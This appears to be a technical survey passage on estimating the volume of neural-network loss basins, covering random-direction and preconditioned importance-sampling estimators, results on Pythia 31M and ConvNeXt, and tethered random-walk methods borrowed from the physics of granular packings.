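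A binary search is more precise than a grid and takes fewer evaluations. It starts with an interval that contains the edge, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the edge, and repeats. Twenty steps shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original length, which leaves an error of less than one order of magnitude for a network of this size. However, a grid can give the distances for many thresholds from one set of loss values.

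Binary search can also skip past the first edge. In the double well (x² − 1)² with a threshold of 0.25, the neighborhood of x = 1 extends 0.293 to the left. A leftward search over distances from 0 to 4 first tests 2, which is the point x = −1. The loss there is zero, so the search continues outward and returns 2.225, the far edge of the other well. A short scan from the anchor before the search makes this less likely.

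The total number of image evaluations is the number of directions times the number of loss evaluations per direction times the number of examples. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, 50,000 passes take three billion image evaluations. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as evaluating it, so this is equivalent to about 17,000 training passes. Using fewer examples reduces the computation, but the result is then the volume for the loss on those examples. Every evaluation has to use the same examples, or the edge will move during the search.

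### Filter-normalized directions

Measured distances depend on the scale of the weights, which can make one minimum look misleadingly wider than another. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained a VGG-9 image network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added a penalty on large weights during training, the small-batch minimum looked sharper, yet it still generalized better. The plots mainly reflected the size of the weights, which doesn't affect this network's outputs because it uses normalization layers.

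Their remedy is filter normalization. A filter here is the set of weights that produces one unit's input, or one feature map in a convolutional network. They draw a random Gaussian direction d and rescale the part d_f that belongs to each filter f:

d_f → d_f · ‖θ_f‖ / ‖d_f‖,

where θ_f is the filter's weight vector in the trained network. Every filter then moves by the same fraction of its own length. In plots along such directions, Li and colleagues found that sharper minima had higher test error.

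Their method works well for plots, but an exact volume formula needs directions that can point anywhere. Li and colleagues' rescaling fixes how much each filter moves relative to the others. If there is more than one filter, this excludes almost all of the sphere, so the average of rⁿ is no longer a volume. The version in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* only multiplies by ‖θ_f‖, without dividing by ‖d_f‖. This is the same as drawing uniform directions in new coordinates, in which each weight is divided by the length of its filter. If we also measure the distance in those coordinates, the volume formula holds, and we can convert the result back to ordinary volume:

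log V(ordinary) = log V(normalized) + Σ_f m_f log ‖θ_f‖,

where m_f is the number of weights in filter f. If all the filters of one network are 1% longer than those of another, and both have 235,000 weights, the conversion changes the difference between their log-volumes by about 1,000 orders of magnitude.

Drawing directions in the new coordinates but measuring distance in the original ones gives the wrong volume. Suppose an ellipse has half-axes 1 and 10, and the two filter lengths are also 1 and 10. In the new coordinates the ellipse becomes the unit disk, with area π, and multiplying by 10, the product of the filter lengths, gives the correct area of 10π. If we use the same directions but measure the distance from the center to the boundary in the original coordinates, the average squared distance is 50.5, so the estimated area is 50.5π.

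Huang and colleagues describe filter normalization slightly differently, as rescaling the network's own filters to length 1. When a normalization layer follows each filter, this rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged and gives the same normalized volume as the method in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. The measurement may also hold some weights fixed, as Li and colleagues do with the normalization layers' parameters in their plots. In that case, n in the formula is the number of weights that vary, and the result is the volume of a slice through the neighborhood.

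### Why a typical direction gives too small a volume

An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10 has 10^500 times the volume of the unit ball, because the ratio of the volumes is the product of the half-axes.

The distance to its surface in the direction u satisfies

1/r² = Σᵢ uᵢ²/aᵢ².

The squares uᵢ² add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the values 1/aᵢ². If we set the loss threshold to ½, these values equal the curvatures λᵢ, which here are 1 for the short axes and 0.01 for the long ones. Li and colleagues similarly note that the curvatures in their plots of random slices are weighted averages of the curvatures in the full space, with random weights.

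With 1,000 dimensions, the random weights hardly affect the average. The share of a direction's squared length along the long axes averages one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.022, so it is between 43% and 57% for nearly every direction. This is an example of concentration of measure, in which a quantity that depends a little on each of many coordinates is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional sphere.

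The average curvature is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, so a typical distance is 1/√0.505 ≈ 1.41. Raising this distance to the power 1,000 gives about 10^148, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small.

In general, the typical r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The volume depends on the product of the half-axes, and therefore on the geometric mean of their squares. The harmonic mean is smaller than the geometric mean unless all the half-axes are equal. For example, if half of the squared half-axes are 1 and half are 100, the harmonic mean is about 1.98 and the geometric mean is 10.

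Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions that random sampling almost never draws. A random point inside the ellipsoid is typically about 7.1 from the center, with 99% of its squared distance along the long axes. In the direction of such a point, rⁿ is about 10^852, but the chance of drawing a direction like this is only about 1 in 10^352. Their product is the correct volume, 10^500. The method works well in the plane. For an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 10, 3,000 directions usually give the area to within a few percent.

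Real neighborhoods are not exact ellipsoids, and their spectra often include a few curvatures far from the rest. Scherlis and Belrose expect these outliers to worsen the underestimate by concentrating even more of the volume in rare directions.

### How much the samples scatter

We can calculate how much log rⁿ varies between directions. Write q for 1/r², so that log rⁿ = −(n/2) log q. If q stays close to its mean, a small change in q changes log q by the same fraction, which gives

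Var(log rⁿ) ≈ (n²/4) · Var(q) / E[q]².

The mean of q is the average curvature. To find its variance, we need two averages for a random unit vector. The average of uᵢ⁴ is 3/(n(n + 2)), and the average of uᵢ²uⱼ² for two different coordinates is 1/(n(n + 2)). Expanding the square of q and subtracting the square of its mean leaves

Var(q) = 2/(n + 2) · Var(λ).

Scherlis and Belrose give the same expression. Inserting it into the line above gives

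Var(log rⁿ) ≈ n²/(2(n + 2)) · Var(λ)/E[λ]².

Their paper has n³ where this formula has n², which appears to be an error. In the ellipsoid with 1,000 dimensions, Var(λ)/E[λ]² is about 0.96, so the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 21.9 in natural logarithms, or about 9.5 orders of magnitude. The true volume is then 37 standard deviations above a typical sample. With n³, the standard deviation would be about 300 orders of magnitude, so the true volume would be only 1.2 standard deviations away, and a few random directions would seem to be enough to estimate it.

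Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the standard deviation is of order n, the number of weights, when the spread of the curvatures is about as large as their mean. The corrected formula gives order √n. For a million weights and Var(λ)/E[λ]² = 1, the standard deviation is about 307 orders of magnitude instead of 307,000.

Samples from real networks can still scatter much more than this, because a few large curvatures often dominate the spectrum. If P is the participation ratio (roughly the number of curvatures that dominate), then Var(λ)/E[λ]² = n/P − 1. When P is much smaller than n, the variance of log rⁿ is about n²/(2P), so if P stays fixed as networks grow, the standard deviation grows in proportion to n. For a network with 4,611 weights and a participation ratio of 23, like the memory networks of Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, the formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 290 orders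 of magnitude. It would be about 21 if the standard deviation of the curvatures were equal to their mean.

### The gap from taking logarithms

The estimated volume is right on average, but its logarithm is too small on average because, by Jensen's inequality, the mean of the logs is never more than the log of the mean. For example, the average of 1 and 10^100 has a base-10 logarithm of about 100, but the average of their base-10 logarithms is 50.

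If log rⁿ were normally distributed with standard deviation σ in natural logarithms, the gap for a single sample would be σ²/2, which gives another check on the variance formula. When all the curvatures are close to their mean, the actual gap between the ellipsoid's log-volume and a typical sample is approximately (n/4) · Var(λ)/E[λ]². This is half the variance from the corrected formula, while the printed formula would make the gap n times too large.

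Measuring σ and adding σ²/2 can still leave the estimate far too low. For the ellipsoid with half-axes 1 and 10, this correction adds about 104 orders of magnitude, less than a third of the missing 352. The distribution of log rⁿ looks normal near its center, but its upper tail, which contains the volume, is much heavier than a normal distribution's.

Sampling more directions raises the estimate very slowly. The largest value of rⁿ usually dominates the average over k directions, so the log of the estimate is close to n log r_max − log k + log ωₙ. The table gives the median estimate for the ellipsoid, in multiples of the unit ball's volume.

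| Number of directions | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^148 |
| 50 | 10^169 |
| 500 | 10^176 |
| 3,000 | 10^181 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^193 |
| True volume | 10^500 |

Increasing the number of directions from 50 to 500 changes the estimate by only seven orders of magnitude, although both estimates are more than 300 orders of magnitude too low. Similar estimates from different numbers of directions therefore don't show that either is accurate. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500. This is good evidence that sampling noise did not produce the trends, but it cannot rule out large differences in the volume that both runs missed.

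Because a single direction can determine the result, chance can make a small neighborhood look larger than a big one. When Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around a normally trained image network using 1,000 random directions, one outlier dominated the estimate.

### Why the estimate is a safe lower bound

An estimate this far off is still useful as a lower bound. The estimated volume is never negative, and its expected value is V. By Markov's inequality, the probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of m or more is therefore at most 1/m, because more frequent overestimates of that size would push the expected value above V. For example, the chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude or more is at most 10^(−100). This bound holds for any shape of region, number of dimensions or number of directions.

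An error of 100 orders of magnitude is small here, because the samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a very confident lower bound on the volume of the star-shaped neighborhood, and so on the volume of any larger region that contains it.

Markov's inequality accounts only for the randomness of the sampled directions, not for errors in finding the basin's edge along them. If the search overshoots every edge by 0.1% in a network with a million weights, the estimate rises by 434 orders of magnitude. Skipping past the first edge can have a much larger effect. The inequality also doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true volume, so the difference between two networks' estimated log-volumes doesn't bound the difference between their true log-volumes.

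### Sensitivity to the trace and to the number of samples

*Hessian and Basin volume* raises two objections to this method. First, the ellipsoid that approximates the neighborhood is usually infinite, so the median estimate grows without limit as the number of samples increases. Second, practical runs use far too few samples to estimate the determinant of the Hessian, so their estimates track something close to its trace instead.

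An infinite strip in the plane illustrates the first objection. A strip that extends 1 unit to either side of the anchor has infinite area, but every random direction that is not exactly parallel to it gives a finite distance to the edge. The median estimate of the area grows in proportion to the number of directions, from about 440 with 100 directions to about 44,000 with 10,000.

In many dimensions, the estimate can keep growing as directions are added even when the volume is finite. The estimates for the finite ellipsoid in the table above do this, and would keep rising until the number of directions approached 10^352. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports that its absolute volumes almost always increase with more directions, and therefore compares only the relative sizes of minima within one architecture. Such comparisons need the same number of directions for every network.

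The second objection follows from the concentration of the average curvature. The trace of the Hessian is n times the average curvature, so for a loss threshold of c a typical distance is

r ≈ √(2cn / tr H).

The table compares four regions in 1,000 dimensions. The first three have 500 half-axes of length 1 and differ only in the other 500. The fourth is a ball. Volumes are again given as multiples of the unit ball's volume.

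| Region | Average curvature | True volume | Median estimate, 3,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long half-axes of 10 | 0.505 | 10^500 | 10^181 |
| Long half-axes of 100 | 0.50005 | 10^1000 | 10^184 |
| Infinitely long half-axes | 0.5 | Infinite | 10^184 |
| Ball of radius 1.58 | 0.4 | 10^199 | 10^199 |

Making the long axes ten times longer adds 500 orders of magnitude to the volume but only about three to the estimate, which is less than the scatter between single samples. The ball has by far the smallest volume but gets the largest estimate, because its average curvature is the lowest.

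The method can rank two networks wrongly even though each estimate is a valid lower bound. When one network gets a much larger estimate than another, the safest conclusion is that its loss rises more slowly in typical directions. We can conclude that its neighborhood also has more volume only if we assume that the flattest directions do not reverse the ranking.

*Hessian and Basin volume* reports simulations confirming that the method is flawed when n is very large. Adding a constant to every curvature, as in the post's determinant formula, solved the first problem by making the volume finite. The second problem remained because there were still too few samples to find the directions that contain most of the volume.

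## Improving the random-direction estimate by importance sampling

Random directions give too small a volume because they almost never point where the region is longest. Importance sampling draws the long directions more often and gives each of them less weight to correct for the oversampling. Scherlis and Belrose built such a method and applied it to networks with up to 31 million parameters.

### Tilting the directions

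The method needs a preconditioner, here a symmetric matrix P with positive eigenvalues and determinant 1. We draw a uniformly random unit vector u as before, compute v = Pu, and divide v by its length to get a new unit vector v̂. We then measure the distance r(v̂) from the anchor to the edge and estimate the volume from k directions as

V ≈ ωₙ · (1/k) Σᵢ r(v̂ᵢ)ⁿ / |vᵢ|ⁿ.

The weight 1/|v|ⁿ follows from a change of coordinates. Let y = P⁻¹x, where x is the position relative to the anchor. Since P has determinant 1, the region has the same volume in the new coordinates. Moving a distance t along u in the new coordinates takes us to x = tPu = t|v|v̂ in the old ones, so we reach the edge at t = r(v̂)/|v|. Substituting this distance into the plain formula gives the estimator above. The method draws v̂ with |v|ⁿ times the density of a uniform direction, and dividing by |v|ⁿ cancels this factor.

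For an ellipsoid, the right P gives the exact volume from a single direction. Let the half-axes be a₁, …, aₙ, with geometric mean g, and let P scale each axis by aᵢ/g. Then gPu lies on the surface for every u, so with v = Pu, the ratio r(v̂)/|v| is always g, and gⁿ is the product of the half-axes. For example, suppose an ellipse has half-axes 1 and 10, and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then v is about (0.19, 2.53), with length 2.54, and the distance to the edge along v is about 8.02. The ratio is √10, so the estimate is 10π, the exact area.

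The determinant of P has to be very close to 1. In a network with 3.4 million weights, making every entry of P 0.1% too large lowers the estimate by nearly 1,500 orders of magnitude.

### What an imperfect preconditioner does

In practice we don't know the half-axes. The table shows the estimate from one typical direction when we build P using the wrong length for the long half-axes. The ellipsoid is the earlier one, with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10.

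| Assumed length of the long half-axes | Typical estimate, in unit balls |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preconditioner) | 10^148 |
| 5 | 10^451 |
| 10 (correct) | 10^500 |
| 20 | 10^451 |
| 100 | 10^148 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−349) |

A preconditioner that is off by a factor of two still recovers most of the missing volume. One that stretches ten times too far is as bad as no stretching at all, and stretching further is worse.

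None of the typical estimates exceeds the true volume. The preconditioned estimator is still unbiased and never negative, so by Markov's inequality large overestimates are extremely unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose therefore judge preconditioners by how large an estimate each gives. Trying 100 settings and keeping the largest result makes an overestimate of a given size at most 100 times as likely, which hardly matters on this scale.

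This rule only works for estimates of the same network. If P fits one network better than another, their estimates can differ even when their volumes are equal. In the table, the estimate for the same ellipsoid rises by 303 orders of magnitude when P improves from no stretching to half the right amount. Scherlis and Belrose were aware of this problem and always show the plain estimate next to the preconditioned one.

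### The preconditioners they tried

If the cost function is exactly quadratic, each half-axis of the basin is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the curvature along it, so the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2). Real Hessians have some zero or negative curvatures, so Scherlis and Belrose stretch each eigenvector by 1/(√|λ| + ε) and then rescale P to determinant 1. The constant ε limits the stretching. With ε = 0.1, a completely flat direction is stretched 11 times as much as a direction with curvature 1.

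The full Hessian is manageable for a network with 4,810 weights, where it has about 23 million entries, but it would have about 930 trillion for Pythia 31M. A less demanding option is to use only the diagonal of H, which has one curvature per weight, and stretch along the weight axes. Computing the diagonal exactly takes as much work as computing the full matrix, but the HesScale method approximates it quickly.

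The Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, called the second moment. Squared gradients tend to be larger where the curvature is larger, so the second moment can also stand in for the diagonal of the Hessian.

Scherlis and Belrose compared these options on a small network with 4,810 weights, trained on handwritten digits. They used 3,000 directions for each preconditioner, measured the KL divergence on 773 held-out images, and, for each estimate, chose the ε that made it largest.

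| Preconditioner | Best ε | Estimate compared with plain directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian of the KL divergence | 0.1 | About the same |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | 0.01 | Much larger |
| HesScale | 0.01 | Much larger |
| Adam's second moment | 0.001 | Much larger |
| Adam's first moment | 0.001 | In between |

The full Hessian contains the most information and would work perfectly if the neighborhood were an ellipsoid, so its poor result surprised them. They suggest a kind of overfitting may be the cause, with the flattest directions right at the anchor slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the whole neighborhood. They add that this doesn't explain why restricting the stretching to the weight axes helps so much.

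Part of the answer could be that diagonal forms stretch less. Each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so the entries vary less than the eigenvalues do. For example, if there are two weights, and the curvatures are 1 and 0.0001 along axes at 45 degrees to them, both diagonal entries are about 0.5. The diagonal form then stretches both directions equally, while the full Hessian with a negligible ε stretches one direction 100 times as much as the other. If the cost rises faster than quadratically farther out, that much stretching can make the estimate worse, as in the lower rows of the ellipsoid table. But ε is meant to prevent excessive stretching, so this can't be the full explanation.

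For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose used Adam's second moment for preconditioning. This raised the estimates and reduced their scatter on both Pythia 31M and ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million weights. The new estimates were several standard deviations above most of the plain samples, so they think drawing more plain directions could not have matched them. The poisoned ConvNeXt had the smaller volume with or without preconditioning.

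Sampling noise remained even with a good preconditioner. On the small network, the combined estimate from 3,000 directions was still almost equal to the largest single sample.

### Replacing ordinary volume with a Gaussian

Some directions don't affect the outputs at all, so r can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by measuring the neighborhood with the Gaussian from which the starting weights come. If q is its density and θ₀ is the anchor, each direction now contributes

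(nωₙ / |v|ⁿ) · ∫₀^r(v̂) q(θ₀ + t·v̂) tⁿ⁻¹ dt,

and the estimate is the average over directions. The factor nωₙ is the surface area of the unit sphere. With a constant density of 1, the integral is rⁿ/n and we get the previous estimator back. Their printed formula has u inside the density where v̂ belongs, which appears to be a slip.

Suppose every starting weight has standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the integrand is then, up to a constant,

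−(2t·(θ₀ · v̂) + t²)/(2σ²) + (n − 1) log t.

The integrand is the product of a power of t, which grows with distance, and a Gaussian, which becomes small at large distances. If v̂ is perpendicular to θ₀, this product peaks at t = σ√(n − 1). With a million weights, the peak is at about 1,000σ and has a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. The exact position of an edge well beyond the peak has practically no effect on the integral, so an infinite r is not a problem.

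If the edge is much closer than the peak, almost all of the integral comes from a very thin layer just inside the edge. With a million weights, the integrand grows by a factor of about 2.7 over the last millionth of the distance to the edge, so an ordinary grid of values would be far too coarse. Scherlis and Belrose instead approximate the logarithm of the integrand by a quadratic. This makes the integrand a Gaussian in t, which they integrate with a numerically stable version of the error function. They report that the approximation error is smaller than the rounding error.

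The Gaussian is centered at zero, not at the anchor. A later post by EleutherAI explains that this matches the distribution of weights at initialization, and mentions that work on learning coefficients centers the Gaussian at the trained network instead.

### The estimate for Pythia 31M

The estimated probability for Pythia 31M, 10^(−3.6 × 10^8) or about 1.2 billion bits, is for a KL divergence threshold of 0.01 nats. Scherlis and Belrose measured the divergence on 20 passages of text totaling 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's documentation, EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M*, lists exactly 30,494,720 weights, so the estimate is 39.2 bits per weight. According to the documentation, the same address held a version trained on deduplicated text until February 2026, so the 2025 estimate is probably for that version.

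The file listing for EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* shows that its weights are stored at half precision (16 bits each). The entire trained model therefore fits in about 490 million bits, less than half the estimate.

The two figures are consistent because they are based on different ways of counting bits per weight. In a 16-bit format, every value takes 16 bits. Under a Gaussian, a weight z standard deviations from zero takes 0.72z² bits for its size alone, which is 18 bits at five standard deviations and 72 bits at ten.

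This penalty probably accounts for much of the 39 bits. If the trained weights were still the size of typical starting weights, 39 bits per weight would give the neighborhood the volume of a cube with sides of about six trillionths of a standard deviation. 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so a search along random directions could hardly have found an edge that close.

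The estimate is also only a lower bound on the probability, so the number of bits is an upper bound, and there is reason to think it is too high. About 26 million of the model's weights are in two tables, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them, each with 256 numbers per token for 50,304 tokens. The test passages contain at most 10,926 different tokens, so at least 10 million weights in the reading table have no effect on the measured divergence. These weights should add no bits, but an estimator that rarely finds the flattest directions will add bits for them anyway.

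### Changing the threshold

Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia 31M's basin volume grows as c^(n/2), where c is the threshold, so a plot of log-volume against log c has slope n/2. They got a similar result for ConvNeXt at thresholds between 10^(−5) and 10^(−2) nats.

They contrast this with measurements of the learning coefficient, the corresponding exponent for the loss, which is below n/2 in practice. They suggest that the KL divergence has fewer degenerate directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian smoothly cuts off flat directions. To test the second idea, they propose dropping the Gaussian integral and adding a quadratic term to the cost.

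But the slope could also come from the estimator. Nearly every random direction has some component along the curved axes, so the distance r at which the cost reaches the threshold c grows as the square root of c, and rⁿ grows as c^(n/2), however many other axes are flat. If at least 10 million of Pythia's weights are free on the test passages and the cost is quadratic in the rest, the true slope is at most about 10.2 million, while n/2 is 15.2 million. A measured slope of n/2 is therefore a sign that the estimate is missing the free weights, rather than good evidence that the neighborhood is an ellipsoid.

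The preconditioner fails at very high thresholds. From about 10 nats upward, a perplexity of over 20,000, Adam's second moment gave smaller estimates for Pythia than plain directions did. For ConvNeXt this happened at a lower threshold. Raising ε helped for Pythia. The reason may be that the edge is so far away that the curvature near the anchor no longer describes the region, in which case a larger ε would help by making the stretching milder. At 10^(−6) nats, the estimate for the poisoned ConvNeXt collapsed because of rounding.

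### How the volume changes during training

Scherlis and Belrose predicted that the volume would tend to fall during training, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. For Pythia 31M, the volume dropped quickly at first and then fell smoothly and roughly exponentially. The plain and preconditioned estimates fell in parallel, so the trend does not depend on the preconditioner. Part of the decline could still come from the Gaussian measure, which gives a neighborhood less volume as the weights grow, even if its shape and size stay the same.

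In later experiments, EleutherAI found less support for volume as a measure of complexity. It measured untrained networks with one to five additional layers, five activation functions and weight scales that varied by a factor of ten. Larger weights and more layers should give more complex functions and so smaller volumes, but the measured volumes did not follow this pattern. When the researchers trained networks on modular addition, the volume generally fell. However, networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, although more of the GELU networks grokked.

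### The tyche library and the missing reference value

The code for the method is public. EleutherAI's *Tyche* (2024) describes the library as very fast but liable to "dramatic underestimates of basin size". In the April 2025 version, the library's interface for general language models did not yet support preconditioners, so it gave only the estimate without preconditioning. The documentation's example uses ten directions.

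The library also reports the KL divergence it reached in each direction, which should be within 10% of the threshold. For a quadratic cost, a 10% overshoot in every direction would raise the estimate for Pythia 31M by about 630,000 orders of magnitude. That is only 0.2% of the total, but it could matter when comparing two similar networks.

EleutherAI hoped local volume could help detect unusual model behavior. Treating inputs with small local volumes as anomalous scored 0.38, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A method based on the network's activations scored 0.76. After these and other negative results, EleutherAI had no plans to continue this research.

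Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. A larger estimate is better, but nobody knows how much larger it could get. For a network with thousands of weights, there is usually no exact value to compare the estimate with.

Volume estimates can be checked against theory in simpler models. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure how much low-loss space there is at each distance from a trained network, using networks with about 2,500 weights. They use importance sampling, followed by sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples toward low loss in stages. Before applying their estimator to these networks, they compared it with a theoretical calculation for a perceptron, a single-layer network. A similar comparison could show how much volume an estimate using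 preconditioned directions misses, at least for a perceptron.

For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower method as the reference. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds noise to gradient descent so that the parameters keep moving through the region instead of settling at one point. Thermodynamic integration then combines a series of these runs into a volume estimate. EleutherAI began to implement this in a companion package, palamedes, which was still unfinished in April 2025.

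## Measuring volume with tethered random walks from statistical physics

Physicists who study how grains pack together also need to measure the volumes of high-dimensional regions, and their method works in hundreds of dimensions. It uses random walks that stay inside the region, so it doesn't rely on hitting the region's long, thin parts by chance.

### Why random points miss a hypercube

Casiulis and Martiniani illustrate the problem with a hypercube, whose volume is known exactly. If each of the n coordinates ranges from −1 to 1, the volume is 2ⁿ, and the center is at distance 1 from every face and √n from every corner. For a random point in the cube, each squared coordinate averages ⅓, so its distance from the center is typically about √(n/3). In 100 dimensions that is 5.8, compared with 1 for the center of a face. Nearly all the volume therefore lies toward the corners, which extend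 far from the center but are very thin. Casiulis and Martiniani compare such parts of a region to tentacles.

| Dimensions | Share of the enclosing ball that the cube fills | Share of the cube that the largest ball inside it fills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| 30 | 3 × 10^(−9) | 2 × 10^(−14) |
| 100 | 5 × 10^(−31) | 2 × 10^(−70) |
| 500 | 10^(−156) | 2 × 10^(−519) |

The simplest way to estimate the cube's volume is to draw random points in the enclosing ball and count how many land in the cube. Casiulis and Martiniani tried this with 10^8 points and measured a volume of essentially zero from about 30 dimensions up. In 30 dimensions, the expected number of those points that land in the cube is only about one third.

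Sampling random points at the distance where most of the cube's volume lies would not solve the problem. In 1,000 dimensions, they estimate that such a point has about a 1 in 10^76 chance of being inside the cube. Measuring the distance to the cube's edge in random directions works better, but in 100 dimensions a typical direction still gives a volume 13 orders of magnitude too small.

### Walks on springs

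A walker starts at the anchor x₀ and repeatedly proposes small random steps. If a step would leave the region, the walker stays where it is for that turn. In the long run, it spends equal time in equal volumes. If it spends 1% of its time in a ball of known volume, the region is 100 times as large as the ball. But in the 100-dimensional cube, the walker would spend only a fraction 2 × 10^(−70) of its time in the largest ball that fits inside.

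To bridge this gap, we tie the walker to the anchor with a spring of stiffness k. The walker accepts every step inside the region that brings it closer to the anchor. It accepts a step that raises its squared distance by Δ with probability exp(−½kΔ). The density of its visits is then proportional to exp(−½k|x − x₀|²), and integrating this over the region A gives

v(k) = ∫_A exp(−½k|x − x₀|²) dx.

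Without a spring, k is zero and v(0) is the volume we want. If the spring is very stiff, the walker rarely reaches the edge, so v(k) is nearly equal to the full Gaussian integral, (2π/k)^(n/2).

In physics, v(k) is a partition function and f(k) = −log v(k) is a free energy. Physicists already had methods for calculating free-energy differences in crystals, and Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, applied one of them, thermodynamic integration, to basins. The derivative of f(k) is half the walker's average squared distance from the anchor. Integrating from no spring to the stiffest spring, K, gives

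log V = (n/2) log(2π/K) + log R + ½ ∫₀ᴷ ⟨|x − x₀|²⟩ₖ dk.

The angle brackets mean the average over a walk with stiffness k. R is the share of the stiffest spring's Gaussian that lies inside the region, and we can measure it by drawing points from that Gaussian. Xu and colleagues made K large enough for R to exceed 0.9.

For the interval from −1 to 1 and K = 100, the first term is −1.384, the second is practically zero and the third is 2.077, which add up to 0.693, or log 2. Each coordinate of the hypercube behaves like this interval, so in 100 dimensions the first and third terms are −138.4 and 207.7, which add up to 69.3, or log 2^100. The only quantities needed from the walks are average squared distances, which range from about 33 without a spring to 1 with the stiffest.

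### Swapping walkers and combining their results

A loosely tied walker can get stuck in one tentacle for a long time. Parallel tempering reduces this problem by running walkers with many different stiffnesses at once and occasionally proposing that two of them swap positions. If their stiffnesses are kᵢ and kⱼ and their distances from the anchor are rᵢ and rⱼ, they swap with probability

min(1, exp[½(kⱼ − kᵢ)(rⱼ² − rᵢ²)]).

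A swap that gives the more distant position to the looser spring is always accepted. The reverse swap is accepted only with some probability. For example, if the spring with stiffness 10 has a position at squared distance 8 and the spring with stiffness 12 has one at squared distance 7, the probability of accepting a swap is about 0.37. Through a series of swaps, a position deep in one tentacle can pass to a stiff spring, return to the core and then move out into another tentacle.

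Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, replaced the integral with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). This method pools the positions from all the walks and gives less weight to positions that the walks, taken together, visit more often. If walk j contributes Nⱼ independent positions, the free energies satisfy

f(k) = −log Σₐ [ exp(−½k rₐ²) / Σⱼ Nⱼ exp(f(kⱼ) − ½kⱼ rₐ²) ],

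where a runs over all the pooled positions and rₐ is the distance of position a from the anchor. The free energies appear on both sides, so a computer solves the equations by iteration.

The solution leaves one additive constant open. To fix it, we choose a ball inside the region and use the same formula to estimate the ball's free energy, counting only positions inside it. The volume then follows from

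log V = log V(ball) + f(ball) − f(0).

MBAR needs neighboring walks to overlap in the distances they cover, but it also estimates its own statistical error and can use springs with negative stiffness, which push walkers outward into the tentacles. Martiniani and colleagues found excellent agreement between MBAR and thermodynamic integration on sphere packings.

Noise can make the result too high or too low, so unlike the random-direction estimate, it is not a confident lower bound. The error estimate also can't account for a tentacle that no walker has entered.

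### The hypercube test

Casiulis and Martiniani tested MBAR on hypercubes using at least 64 walks, rising to one for every five dimensions in the largest cubes. Each walk took half a million steps and attempted a swap every ten steps. The error grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions and was below 10% (about 0.04 orders of magnitude) at 500 dimensions. The total number of samples was similar to the number of random points that had failed at 30 dimensions.

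The number of walks also grows slowly. If the springs hold the walkers at evenly spaced distances, measuring the cube takes about n/√6 walks. Casiulis and Martiniani calculate that a better choice of stiffnesses would reduce this to the order of √n.

### Measurements on packings of disks and spheres

For packings, the region is the basin of attraction of one stable arrangement, and the coordinates are the positions of all the particles. After every proposed step, the program has to follow the energy downhill from the new point to check that it still leads to the same arrangement.

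Xu and colleagues checked the method on packings of 8 to 16 disks, which have up to 32 coordinates. With so few disks, they could also measure the basins directly by starting from up to 10^8 random arrangements and counting how often each stable arrangement came up. The two sets of volumes agreed closely.

In *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015) moved to three-dimensional systems of up to 128 spheres, whose basins have 381 dimensions once the center of mass is fixed. They measured about 1,000 basins for each system size. Each basin took between 10 and 300 hours on a multi-core machine, and the whole project took roughly ten million processor hours.

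They also found that a basin's volume falls as a power of the packing's pressure. Casiulis and Martiniani found a similar relation with energy in two-dimensional packings, where lower-energy minima have larger basins. This resembles the volume hypothesis but doesn't support it directly, because the hypothesis compares networks that fit their training data equally well.

The 2016 study of basin shapes used 32 spheres, which gave each basin 93 dimensions. Each basin had a round core, beyond which the share of directions still inside the basin fell exponentially with distance. In disordered packings, this share was about 10^(−30) at the distances that contributed most of the volume. Martiniani and colleagues point out that even a hypercube looks threadlike outside its core, so earlier researchers' descriptions of basins as threadlike are not evidence that basins have a complicated shape.

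In disordered packings, the minimum also lay away from the basin's center of mass, and the distribution of volume resembled that of a cube measured from one of its corners. An off-center anchor can make random directions much less useful. From the corner of a 93-dimensional cube, only about 1 in 10^28 directions points into the cube.

The method's best-known use is a test of a conjecture about granular materials. In the late 1980s, Edwards and Oakeshott proposed that all stable packings of a given set of grains at a given density are equally likely. *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 64 disks by comparing two entropies. Apart from a shared constant, one is log Ω, where Ω is the number of stable packings. The other is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of packing i, which equals its basin's share of the total volume.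 The two are equal only if every packing is equally likely. For example, with two basins that fill 90% and 10% of the space, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.33.

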